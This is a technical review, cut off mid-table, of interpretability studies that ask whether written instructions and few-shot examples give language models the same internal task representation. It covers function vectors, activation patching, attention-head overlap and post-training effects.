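# Do instructions and examples give a language model the same internal representation of a task?

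## Two ways to specify a task, and how researchers find it inside a model

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. People use it by writing the start of a text, called a prompt, whose likely continuation is what they want. Someone who wants the capital of Egypt can list a few completed examples (Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago, France with Paris), then write "Egypt" and leave the capital blank. They can also write the instruction "Map a country to its capital city", followed by "Egypt". A capable model answers "Cairo" to both prompts. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) open *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* with this pair and point out that the two prompts share only the final query.

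Researchers call the finished cases demonstrations, or few-shot examples, and the sentence an instruction. Both lead the model to answer Cairo, which raises the question of whether they also produce the same task representation, the internal activity that makes the model apply the right mapping. This activity is distinct from the activity that encodes the answer. Replacing Egypt with Peru changes the answer but not the task.

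The question matters in practice because a model's performance can depend on how the prompt presents the task. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the same antonym questions varies by as much as a factor of four across prompts. A single internal pattern for each task would also help anyone who wants to monitor which task a model is carrying out. The published answers seem to conflict, but the two groups behind them measured different things. Davidson and colleagues extended a method built for examples to instructions and found mostly different components at work, while Yang and colleagues found that the components whose output names the task are mostly shared. Understanding how these measurements differ requires a rough picture of how a model works internally.

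### Tokens, layers, heads and the residual stream

A model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, describes a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers. After the last layer, a model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, including Cairo in the Egypt prompts.

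Each layer adds something to the vector and leaves the rest in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. At the last position, with $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}.$$

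Here $m_\ell$ is the output of a block that processes each token position separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th attention head. Each layer has many attention heads that work in parallel and move information between token positions, so they are the obvious place to look for a task. Tokyo, Santiago and Paris all appear earlier in the prompt than the blank after Egypt, so information from them can reach the blank only through attention heads.

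### Activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to find out which internal activity carries a task. They record part of a model's activity while it processes one prompt, write the recording over the same part while the model processes another prompt, and see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the activity from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with, say, one layer's output replaced by the saved version. If probability moves from Rome to Paris, that output carried information about the landmark. The experimenter then repeats the swap for every other layer or head of interest.

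The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. If the first prompt had been the Colosseum sentence in Italian, the same swap would have located the model's handling of language and missed the landmark. The direction of the swap also matters. Copying activity from a prompt where the model succeeds into one where it fails shows what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction and seeing what breaks shows what is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these two tests can give very different results, for instance when a model has spare components that do the same job. The early work on task representations mostly inserted task activity into prompts that lacked the task, so it is evidence of sufficiency.

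### Hendel and colleagues: one hidden state

Two groups extracted tasks from examples in October 2023, independently of each other. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, started from a hypothesis about what a model does with a set of examples $S$ and a query $x$. Write $T([S,x])$ for its output. The hypothesis is that this output splits into two steps,

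$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S)),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ compresses the examples into one vector $\theta$, the task vector, and $f$ applies $\theta$ to the query without looking at the examples again. This could easily be false. A transformer, the kind of network these models are, has access to both the examples and the query in every layer, so it could just as well compare the query with each example in turn.

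Their prompts have the form "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the correct answer is Yellow. To get a $\theta$ that does not depend on the query, they replaced Corn with a dummy query, Plum, and saved the residual stream at the final arrow after some intermediate layer $L$. They then gave the model only the real query and an arrow, with no examples, and overwrote the state at that arrow after layer $L$ with the saved $\theta$. They chose the $L$ that worked best on a separate set of test cases.

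Across 18 simple tasks and seven models of between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters, the patched runs kept around 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that the models reach with examples in the prompt. Without examples or a patch, the models were 10 to 20 per cent accurate. The vector can also override examples in the prompt. When LLaMA 7B was given examples of picking the last item in a list, together with a patched vector for picking the first, it picked the first item 78 per cent of the time. The method has two limits that matter for comparing prompts. The tasks all had one-token answers, and the patch replaces the entire hidden state at one position, so it doesn't show which components built that state.

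### Todd and colleagues: a sum of attention heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, went after those components. Their method has four steps.

They first ran the model on many prompts with examples of a task $t$, keeping only prompts $p$ on which the model ranks the correct answer highest, and averaged the output of each head at the last token:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p).$$

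Averaging over many queries washes out Cairo, Lima and the other individual answers, and leaves what the prompts have in common.

Next they needed a prompt that does not show the task. They took the same kind of example list and shuffled the answers, so that Japan might stand next to Paris and France next to Santiago. In such a prompt $\tilde p$ they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$. This change is the head's causal indirect effect, or CIE:

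$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid\tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

Here $f(\tilde p)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. If Cairo has a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled list and 0.25 once the head's average is in place, the head's CIE is 0.15.

For the third step they averaged each head's CIE over all prompts and all tasks and kept the top scorers, a set $\mathcal{A}$ (a set of heads, unrelated to the step $\mathcal{A}$ in Hendel and colleagues' formula). In GPT-J, a model with 28 layers of 16 heads, they kept 10 heads out of 448. Finally they summed the average outputs of these heads into a function vector for the task,

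$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j}\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j},$$

and tested it by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way up the stack.

On six representative tasks, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent when the prompt contained only the query, and from 39.1 to 90.8 per cent when it also contained shuffled examples. For the much larger Llama 2 (70B), accuracy on queries alone rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten unshuffled examples, so they show how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The vector had little effect when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, which suggests that it triggers later computation and does not itself contain the answer.

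A shuffled list of countries and capitals still shows that the answers are capitals. GPT-J's score of 39.1 per cent on shuffled lists reflects how much information about the task can remain. A head that contributes only "the answer is a city" may therefore add little to such a prompt and get a low CIE, even if it represents that part of the task faithfully. This limitation carries over to later comparisons.

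Both methods have a mixed record on newer models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tried function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, and many of the models showed no improvement or got worse. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) describes extracting both kinds of vector, but its function vectors failed to make Google's Gemma 3 models perform the tasks. One newer way to choose the heads, described in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), ranks them by how far their output on task prompts departs from the output expected on ordinary text, without a patching search. So when a function vector has no effect in a model, the extraction may be at fault, and the model may still represent the task well.

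### Comparing vectors, and translating them into words

Given one vector from examples and another from an instruction, the usual way to compare them is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The vectors $u=(3,4)$ and $v=(4,3)$ both have length 5. Multiplying their matching entries and adding gives $12+12=24$, so their cosine is $24/(5\times5)=0.96$. Doubling $v$ doesn't change the cosine, because cosine ignores length. If $w=(4,-3)$ replaces $v$, the sum and the cosine are both zero, which means the vectors are at right angles. Vectors in models have thousands of entries. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is far from chance.

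A high cosine can also mislead. The vectors $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.98. If the first entry reflects something common to all prompts, such as the question-and-answer layout, and only the second depends on the task, then the cosine is high because of the first entry, even though the second entries have opposite signs.

The logit lens gives a view of what a vector contains. A model turns its last hidden state into word scores by rescaling it and multiplying it by a fixed matrix $W_U$. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied this same final step to hidden states from the middle of the network:

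$$\text{word probabilities} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where LayerNorm is the rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The results often made sense, probably because layers that only add to a running sum have little reason to change its coordinates. Researchers now apply the lens to task vectors and to the output of single heads too. Hendel and colleagues' country-capital vector for LLaMA 13B translates into a mixture of task words ("capital", "cities", "administrative") and possible answers ("Paris", "Madrid", "London"). The function vector that Todd and colleagues extracted for the same task gives only answers, with Moscow and Bangkok at the top, and their antonym vector gives words such as "negate" and "counterpart".

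From the start, nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of the information present. Todd and colleagues tested this by building new vectors that match a function vector's 100 most probable words. For antonyms, accuracy fell from 48.2 per cent with the original to 4.8 per cent with the copy, so those words missed most of what made the vector work. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found a larger gap in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a country-capital vector raised accuracy to 88 per cent, but the lens placed the right capital among its top ten words in at most 7.8 per cent of cases at any layer of the altered runs. Scoring probably explains some of this gap. At the last layer the lens is the model's own output step, yet Nadaf credited the model if the capital appeared anywhere in five generated tokens and checked the lens against a single token. Even so, a vector may carry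 a task when the lens finds no sensible words in it.

### Three senses of "the same representation"

With these tools, "examples and instructions produce the same representation" can mean three things: the same attention heads produce it in both cases, the two vectors point in the same direction, or the vectors are interchangeable, so that either one makes the model do the task on a prompt that doesn't specify it.

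A toy model shows that these are independent. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, both zero on a bare query, and later layers output the capital whenever either number reaches 1. A researcher extracts the output of one head from each kind of prompt.

| What the two prompts share | Examples | Instruction | Cosine | Brings on the task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | head A adds (2, 0) | head A adds (0, 0.5) | 0 | vector from examples |
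| Direction only | head A adds (2, 0) | head B adds (0.5, 0) | 1 | vector from examples |
| Effect only | head A adds (2, 0) | head B adds (0, 2) | 0 | both |

Suppose that wherever the instruction's head adds only 0.5, other heads supply the missing 1.5 during the instruction run. The model then answers Cairo to both prompts in every row. But if a researcher copies only that one head's output into a bare query, the other heads' contribution is missing, and the model does not perform the task.

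Real models can also use the same heads for different tasks. Todd and colleagues used one set of heads for all their tasks, so in GPT-J the antonym and country-capital vectors come from the same ten heads, but they make the model perform different tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yang and colleagues found a head in layer 16 whose output translates into "cities" on country-capital prompts and into "companies" when the prompt asks who makes a product.

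The best evidence that vectors can point in similar directions without having the same effect comes from Nadaf, who extracted vectors for 12 tasks from prompts in eight wordings each and tested every vector on the other wordings. In thousands of pairs, the vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.80, but the transferred vector got fewer than 40 per cent of answers right. Many of these vectors were weak to begin with, since success on a vector's own wording strongly predicted success on the others. After accounting for the task, cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in transfer.

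Work on steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour, shows the opposite case. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) made such vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but all seven types shifted behaviour as intended on average, and none clearly worked best. The effects varied widely from one input to the next, however, and a vector often pushed the model the wrong way.

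## Extracting a function vector from an instruction

Todd and colleagues' method needs examples to compute each head's average output and to build the shuffled-answer prompts that test it. An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" contains no answers to shuffle, so comparing the two kinds of prompt requires adapting the method. Two papers from 2024 had already extracted vectors from prompts that included instructions, but neither is sufficient for this comparison.

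In *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced an "instruction vector" while studying why models lose old skills when they train on new tasks. They extracted it from prompts that held ten worked examples, each with the instruction attached. For the uninformative version they shuffled the answers but kept the instruction, so a head's score reflects what correct examples add when the model already has the instruction. They also took the positions of their ten heads from Todd and colleagues, who had found them with examples. The vector raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B-Chat without examples from 24 to 68 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. But because the vector draws on both instructions and examples, it can't be used to compare them. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and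 Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem but dropped the name and used ordinary function vectors from examples.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, isolated instructions, though of another kind. They took a request for facts about a footballer, wrote a second version that also demanded valid JSON (a data format), and averaged the difference in the residual stream over many such pairs. When the prompt did not state the demand, adding this average difference raised compliance with format demands from about 10 to about 30 per cent across four models. Their vectors for forbidding a word made that word more likely, so they instead built a vector for including the word and subtracted it. A vector of this type can therefore encode what an instruction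 mentions without encoding what it requires. A demand for JSON can be added to almost any request and affects only the form of the answer, whereas "country to capital" determines which answer is correct.

### The adapted method

Davidson and colleagues kept the structure of the original method but replaced the examples with a written instruction. To generate the instructions, they showed Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, some examples of a task without naming it. They asked it to work out the task and write ten prompts that would help a smaller model do it. After 20 rounds they removed duplicates, which left up to about 200 instructions per task. They did this once for short instructions of at most 16 tokens and again for longer ones, most of them no more than 64 tokens. The request for longer instructions forbade examples of the task, because the instructions were meant to replace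 examples.

The large model sometimes guessed badly. For a task of picking out a concept from a list that also contains objects, it wrote one instruction to pick an adverb or adjective and another to pick a verb. Davidson and colleagues partly guarded against this by keeping, for each model and task, only the five instructions that gave the highest accuracy on training data. The results therefore describe unusually good instructions, not the first wording a user might think of.

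With the five instructions chosen, the extraction follows the original four steps with new prompts and settings:

1. Put each instruction in front of many queries and average each head's output over 100 prompts that the model answers correctly, 20 for each instruction.
2. Measure each head's causal indirect effect on 25 uninformative prompts. Here text that does not specify the task replaces the instruction, where the original method used shuffled examples.
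3. Average each head's score over all tasks on which the model does better than chance, and keep the 20 heads with the highest scores.
4. For each task, sum these heads' average outputs into an instruction function vector (instruction FV), and test it by adding it to a new prompt a third of the way up the model.

Davidson and colleagues also reran the original method on the same models with the same training and test split, so each instruction FV has a matching demonstration FV. They used 20 heads for both kinds of FV in every model, whether it had 512 heads or 1,024. The layer a third of the way up was layer 9 of 28 in the 3B Llama models and layer 11 of 32 in the 7B and 8B models that they concentrated on.

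The 12 models have between one and eight billion parameters. Eight are the base and post-trained versions of four Llama models, and the other four are versions of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The 50 tasks are short and simple, and almost all come from Todd and colleagues' collection. In 24 of them the model picks one word from a list of three or five, and most of the others ask for translations, capitals, plurals, a particular letter of a word or something similar. Davidson and colleagues left out six classification tasks, such as labelling the sentiment of a text, because their instructions often didn't specify the expected form of the answer, which examples show automatically. Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer, but it also removes cases in which the two kinds of prompt plainly convey different information.

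They ran each combination of model, task and condition once, with a single random seed. Using one seed is understandable because the extraction alone took about 3,600 runs, but without repeat runs, we can't tell how much an individual accuracy would change with a different sample of queries.

### Three uninformative baselines

Shuffling the outputs in a list of examples removes the correct pairing of inputs with outputs but keeps the prompt's layout, length and vocabulary. There is no equally clean way to remove the task from a written instruction. Scrambling the words of "Map a country to its capital city" would leave "country" and "capital" in the prompt, so the model might still infer the task. Deleting the sentence would remove the task but also shorten the prompt, so a head that responds to any text before the question could get a high score.

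Davidson and colleagues used three kinds of replacement text, which they matched to the instruction in length and in probability. The probability of a text $q$ with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it:

$$P(q)=\prod_{l=1}^{n}P(w_l\mid w_1,\dots,w_{l-1}).$$

Matching this quantity makes the replacement about as predictable to the model as the instruction. Otherwise, a head's score might partly reflect the difference between ordinary and surprising text. The samples below are replacements for the antonym instruction "Create an opposing term".

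| Replacement | Sample | What it has in common with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Equally probable tokens | "Success bearings line example" | length, predictability of each token |
| Wikipedia text | "The adult cattle egret" | approximate length and probability, natural English |
| Instruction for another task | "Provide the plural version" | approximate length and probability, natural English, a request to do something |

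They built the first kind one token at a time. At each position they chose at random among tokens whose log-probability was within 0.1 of the original token's, widening the margin until at least one token qualified. The result is usually nonsense, often with bits of program code or a mix of alphabets. For the second kind they collected about 65,000 openings of Wikipedia passages, took the 100 closest in length to a given instruction, and used those whose probability was closest to the instruction's. They selected the third kind in the same way from the instructions for other tasks.

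Unlike random tokens or a phrase about egrets, a real instruction indicates both that there is a task and which task it is. A head can score well against these two baselines by carrying only the first piece of information. The third baseline, an instruction for another task, also indicates that there is a task, so it favours heads that carry the particular task. The three baselines selected similar heads, although the third differed somewhat from the other two. Davidson and colleagues averaged the scores over all three baselines and both instruction lengths, so their final 20 heads may include some that mainly signal the presence of a task.

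The baseline of other instructions also has a weakness: some of its samples are partly informative. For English-to-Spanish translation, one replacement asks for the German equivalent of an English term. A head that conveys only that the task is translation would add little to this prompt and would get a low score, just as a head that conveys only that the answer is a city does in a shuffled list of capitals. For picking a concept from a list of objects, one replacement is "Find the odd one out among these words", which comes close to describing the task. Averaging over the baselines limits the effect of such samples.

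### How well the vectors work

When Davidson and colleagues added instruction FVs to prompts that contained only a query, accuracy rose from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models. They had not expected this, because people can word the same task in many ways and the model might well have spread an instruction's content too widely for 20 heads to capture. The gain was smaller in the 1B Llama models and larger in OLMo-2. Llama 2, from 2023, showed the same pattern as the newer models.

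Ordinary prompting, with no change to the model's activity, provides a point of comparison. The table shows average accuracy across the tasks, in per cent.

| Model | Query only | Ten shuffled examples | Five best instructions | Ten correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18 | 13 | 55 | 66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 16 | 17 | 66 | 69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15 | 15 | 71 | 75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11 | 19 | 83 | 79 |
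| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 20 | 77 | 82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 18 | 85 | 85 |
| Llama-2-7B | 13 | 14 | 58 | 74 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 7 | 18 | 77 | 80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 | 17 | 82 | 73 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 15 | 18 | 84 | 77 |
| OLMo-2-7B-DPO | 14 | 17 | 83 | 77 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 15 | 16 | 84 | 77 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets 85 per cent right with either the best instructions or ten examples, and 8 per cent with neither. If a model starts at about 10 per cent and an instruction would raise it to 85, a vector that raises it to 50 provides a little over half of the instruction's improvement. The rest could come from heads outside the top 20, or from the blocks that process each token separately. It could also depend on the instruction's own tokens, which later layers can still read in an ordinary run but are absent from a bare query.

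In their first comparison, Davidson and colleagues test demonstration FVs on shuffled examples and instruction FVs on a bare query, so that each vector gets the kind of prompt that fits its origin. Demonstration FVs reach higher accuracies, but the two tests are not equally hard. A shuffled list still gives some information about the task, and the demonstration heads were selected on the same kind of prompt. The instruction heads were selected on prompts with irrelevant text before the query, which the test prompts lack. The causal effect of instructions is also spread more thinly over many heads, which puts any vector built from 20 of them at a disadvantage.

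### Each vector in the other's test

Davidson and colleagues removed part of this imbalance by swapping the tests, adding demonstration FVs to bare queries and instruction FVs to shuffled lists. Both kinds did worse than in their own setting, and performance dropped more for the instruction FVs.

The lower accuracy of demonstration FVs on bare queries is not surprising, because bare queries are harder. Todd and colleagues saw the same gap when they used only examples: with the vector added, GPT-J did much better after shuffled lists than on bare queries. Difficulty does not explain why instruction FVs did worse after shuffled lists, which contain more information than bare queries. A plausible reason is that a shuffled list contains misleading evidence about the task. Demonstration heads are selected for outputs that outweigh ten wrong pairings, whereas instruction heads are selected on prompts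 that contain, at worst, irrelevant text.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the task representation depends on how the prompt presents the task, and they expect this to make it harder to monitor which task a model has inferred. The mismatched tests alone don't establish that the representation differs, because the two kinds of vector were built using different prompts to supply the activity and different uninformative prompts to select the heads. A vector could fail on shuffled lists because of the prompts used to select its heads, even if the model represented the task identically for instructions and examples. The size of the effect also varies by model, and in the OLMo-2 family the two kinds of vector did about equally well in each other's tests.

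How well an FV works also depends on the layer where it is inserted. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction FV did poorly at layer 11. Davidson and colleagues tested every layer and found that in this model the instruction FV worked best after layer 15 and the demonstration FV after layer 8. In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B the order was reversed, with layer 9 best for instructions and layer 13 for examples. In the post-trained versions of both models, a single layer was best for both vectors (layer 11 of 28 in the smaller model, layer 14 of 32 in the larger). Using the best layer for each model raised accuracies but didn't change the overall pattern. These accuracies are an upper bound on what a fixed rule for choosing the layer would achieve, but they also show that a vector that does poorly at one layer can still be usable at another.

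### What post-training changes

Instruction FVs generally work better in post-trained models than in base models. The Llama pairs cannot show which part of post-training is responsible, because each pair includes only the model before post-training and the model after it. OLMo-2 is more useful because its developers released the 7B model after every stage. The base model first goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns from written responses to prompts. Next comes direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. The final stage is reinforcement learning, in which a fixed rule checks whether the model's answers are correct.

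Demonstration FVs worked in all four versions. Davidson and colleagues found that instruction FVs were least accurate in the base model and improved clearly after SFT and again after DPO. Instruction FVs also did better on shuffled lists with the DPO version. Reinforcement learning added little, perhaps because its training data didn't much resemble tasks like naming a capital or an antonym. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model trained on, lists that data as two sets of mathematics problems and a set of prompts with checkable constraints on the response.

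Post-training made the extracted vector markedly more effective but barely improved the model's ability to do these tasks from an instruction. With the five best instructions in the prompt, the base version of OLMo-2 already gets 82 per cent right, and the three later versions get 83 or 84. A model can therefore follow an instruction well even if summing 20 heads does not yield a strong vector.

The same numbers count against Davidson and colleagues' broader suggestion that learning from examples is more basic to language models and that following instructions requires post-training. Base OLMo-2, which has had no post-training, scores 82 per cent with instructions and 73 per cent with examples. The comparison somewhat favours instructions, because the experimenters selected the best five instructions but did not select the examples. Still, a model that needed post-training to follow instructions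 could not score 82 per cent. The results better support the narrower claim that the method recovers less of an instruction's effect before post-training.

The OLMo-2 base model was also trained on some instruction data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a final phase of its training that draws on a pool of about 840 billion tokens. Some 17 billion of these come from FLAN, a collection of tasks with written instructions, and the later fine-tuning data include FLAN examples as well. Because the later versions differ from the base model in having been trained on much more instruction data, comparing them cannot show what a model trained only on ordinary text would do.

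Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, offer a possible reason why a base model can follow an instruction but yield a weak vector: the instruction's effect may depend on several layers together. They worked with the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo-2 at 1B and 7B. They saved the residual stream at the final token of the instruction, before the model reaches the query, and inserted it at a filler token in front of a bare query, first from one layer and then from two layers at once. Using two layers together improved the rank of the correct answer by more than the sum of the two separate improvements, in the base model as well as the later ones. In the 1B models, layers 3 and 7 together had a strong effect on questions about whether an animal can fly, but each had much less effect alone. Ranks do not add up neatly, so the size of the excess depends on the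 measure, but the output scores of the correct answer showed the same pattern.

If information from different layers works mainly in combination, the causal indirect effect will underestimate each head's contribution, because it is measured by restoring one head at a time. Two heads that together produce the right answer could both get low scores and be left out of the top 20. This remains a conjecture about the function vector results, since Bigoulaeva and colleagues did not measure individual heads in this way. They did find that the task is readable in the base model as well as in post-trained versions. In both, a simple linear classifier identified which of their eight tasks an instruction described with more than 98 per cent accuracy, across about 200 rewordings of each contrasting instruction.

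### Post-trained vectors in base models

Instruction FVs may give weaker results in base models because the later layers cannot use them, or because the vectors extracted from base models are deficient. To help separate these explanations, Davidson and colleagues added each post-trained model's instruction FV to the corresponding base model. In three of the five base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2-7B), accuracy on bare queries rose almost to the level that the same vector produced in the post-trained model. The benefit was even more striking on shuffled lists, where instruction FVs otherwise do badly.

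In the two Llama-3.2 base models, the borrowed vectors had little effect or were slightly harmful. Meta made these models by distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Davidson and colleagues do not explain the exception. At 3B, at least, the base model's own instruction FV already worked fairly well, so there was less room for improvement.

Stolfo and colleagues had found a similar transfer for format instructions in Google's Gemma 2 models. Vectors from the post-trained versions also steered the base versions, and at the 2B size they worked better than the base model's own vectors. In both studies, the model that supplied the vectors was trained from the model that received them, with only modest changes to its weights, so neither result implies that vectors transfer between unrelated models. Davidson and colleagues tested no model larger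 than 8B. Todd and colleagues extracted demonstration FVs from a 70B model, but instruction FVs have not been tested at that size.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the transfer also shows that insertion depth, the earlier explanation for its poor result, is only part of the problem. The base model's own instruction FV did little at layer 11 and worked better at layer 15, but the vector from the post-trained version worked in the base model at layer 11. The later layers could evidently respond to a task vector inserted at that depth, so part of the difficulty must lie in the vector that the method extracted from the base model.

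## Which heads cause the task to be done

A demonstration FV and an instruction FV are each the sum of 20 attention heads' outputs. If examples and instructions work through the same parts of the model, the two sets of heads should largely overlap. Davidson and colleagues found that they mostly differ. The two sets share seven heads in the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and only four in the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. But Yang and colleagues found that instructions and examples mostly share the heads whose output names the task.

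### How much overlap to expect

Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 heads in all. If someone drew both lists at random, each head on the first list would have a 20-in-672 chance of also being on the second, so the expected number of shared heads would be

$$20\times\frac{20}{672}\approx 0.6.$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total, and the same calculation gives about 0.4 shared heads by chance. The real lists are mostly distinct, but in both models they share ten to twelve times as many heads as random lists would. Random draws would produce seven or more shared heads about once in 2.5 million attempts in the 3B model, and four or more about once in 2,400 in the 8B model.

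Random choice is a lenient standard, however, because it treats every head as equally likely to be picked, and most heads hardly affect the answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) describes average causal effects that cluster at zero, with a long tail of higher scores. If only 100 heads in the 8B model could noticeably influence a short answer of any kind, two unrelated lists from that pool would share four heads on average, which is the number observed. In the 3B model, a pool of 57 heads would give seven. The true size of the pool is unknown, but heads that help with almost any short answer could produce much of the overlap without carrying a particular task. Similar depth alone could not produce that much, since restricting both lists to the same half of the layers would only double the expected overlap.

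Even a single mechanism would not produce two identical lists, because the scores depend on which prompts the experimenter uses. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* uses a selection method without patching, which picked seven to ten of the same ten heads when run on different portions of the data. That range is a rough ceiling for the overlap. Davidson and colleagues' instruction lists also changed little between short and long instructions. An overlap of 20 or 35 per cent is well below these levels, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain most of the difference. The cut-off at 20 does exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a head that ranks 20th on one list and 21st on the other counts as unshared.

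### Different lists for the same prompt

Even a large difference between two lists need not mean that the model has two mechanisms. Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, compared two ways of choosing heads for instructions alone. One was the causal indirect effect, as Davidson and colleagues had used it. For the other, they marked by hand the words without which an instruction would no longer define its task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". They then worked backwards from the correct answer to estimate how much it depended on each head's attention to those words. With $J$ for the positions of the marked words and $A^h_{S,j}$ for the attention that head $h$ pays from the final position $S$ to position $j$, the head's score is

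$$\rho^h=\sum_{j\in J}\max\big(R(A^h_{S,j}\mid y),\,0\big),$$

where $R$ estimates how much that attention contributed to the answer $y$. One backward pass through the model gives the scores of all heads at once, whereas the causal indirect effect needs a separate run for every head.

The two methods chose mostly different sets of 20 heads, and the few shared heads were in the middle layers. Vectors from either set could make the models perform tasks on bare queries. When Pham and colleagues used one list for all tasks, the attention-based heads did better in all three models tested, by up to 19 percentage points, and only they worked reasonably well for capitalization and translation. With a separate list for each task, the two methods were about equally accurate. Both methods were tested on the same models, tasks and prompts, so two lists can overlap little even when the model represents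 the task in the same way.

Davidson and colleagues used the same formula to score the heads in both lists, so the lists must differ because of the prompts. Part of the difference may come from the uninformative prompts. A shuffled list of examples shows what kind of answer is expected, while a Wikipedia fragment does not. A head that only makes the answer a city could therefore score well in the instruction test and badly in the example test, even if it did the same thing in both ordinary runs.

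This can be checked by recording activity from one format and inserting it into the uninformative prompts of another. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports such a test with open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and it identified the same causal heads as patching within one format. The list of causal heads can therefore stay the same when the layout changes considerably. Davidson and colleagues do not report scoring single heads this way, by inserting instruction activity into shuffled lists, so the effect of their different baselines is unknown.

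### Where the heads lie

In base models, the heads that appear only on the instruction list are on average several layers deeper than those only on the demonstration list. In post-trained models, the two groups have almost the same average depth because the instruction-only heads are in earlier layers than in base models. Davidson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the other model families. The heads shared by both lists tend to be in later layers.

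The depth of the heads could matter, but it doesn't determine where their summed output will be useful. A function vector adds all its heads' outputs at a single layer, a third of the way up the model, so a deep head's output enters the residual stream much earlier than in an ordinary run. If depth matters for this reason, it could explain why the instruction FV worked best at a deeper layer than the demonstration FV in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. But in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, the demonstration FV worked best at the deeper layer, although the instruction-only heads are deeper in that model too.

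The number of shared heads is the same before and after post-training. Davidson and colleagues suggest that post-training leaves the demonstration heads unchanged and creates an alternative mechanism for inferring a task from an instruction. Equal counts are weak evidence for this, since four shared heads before and four after need not be the same four. The causal scores fit the suggestion in the 8B model but not in the 3B model. In the 8B model, the average score of the instruction heads more than doubled with post-training while that of the demonstration heads barely moved, as one would expect if only instruction following had changed. In the 3B model, both averages rose by more than 80 per cent. Each average covers the 20 highest-scoring heads in that version of the model, so the averages don't measure whether individual heads became stronger, but post-training evidently also changed how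 the 3B model uses examples.

### Strong heads and many weak ones

The top demonstration heads have much larger causal effects than the top instruction heads. The table gives the ratio of their average causal indirect effects, demonstration to instruction, for lists of three lengths.

| Model | Top 10 heads | Top 20 heads | Top 100 heads |
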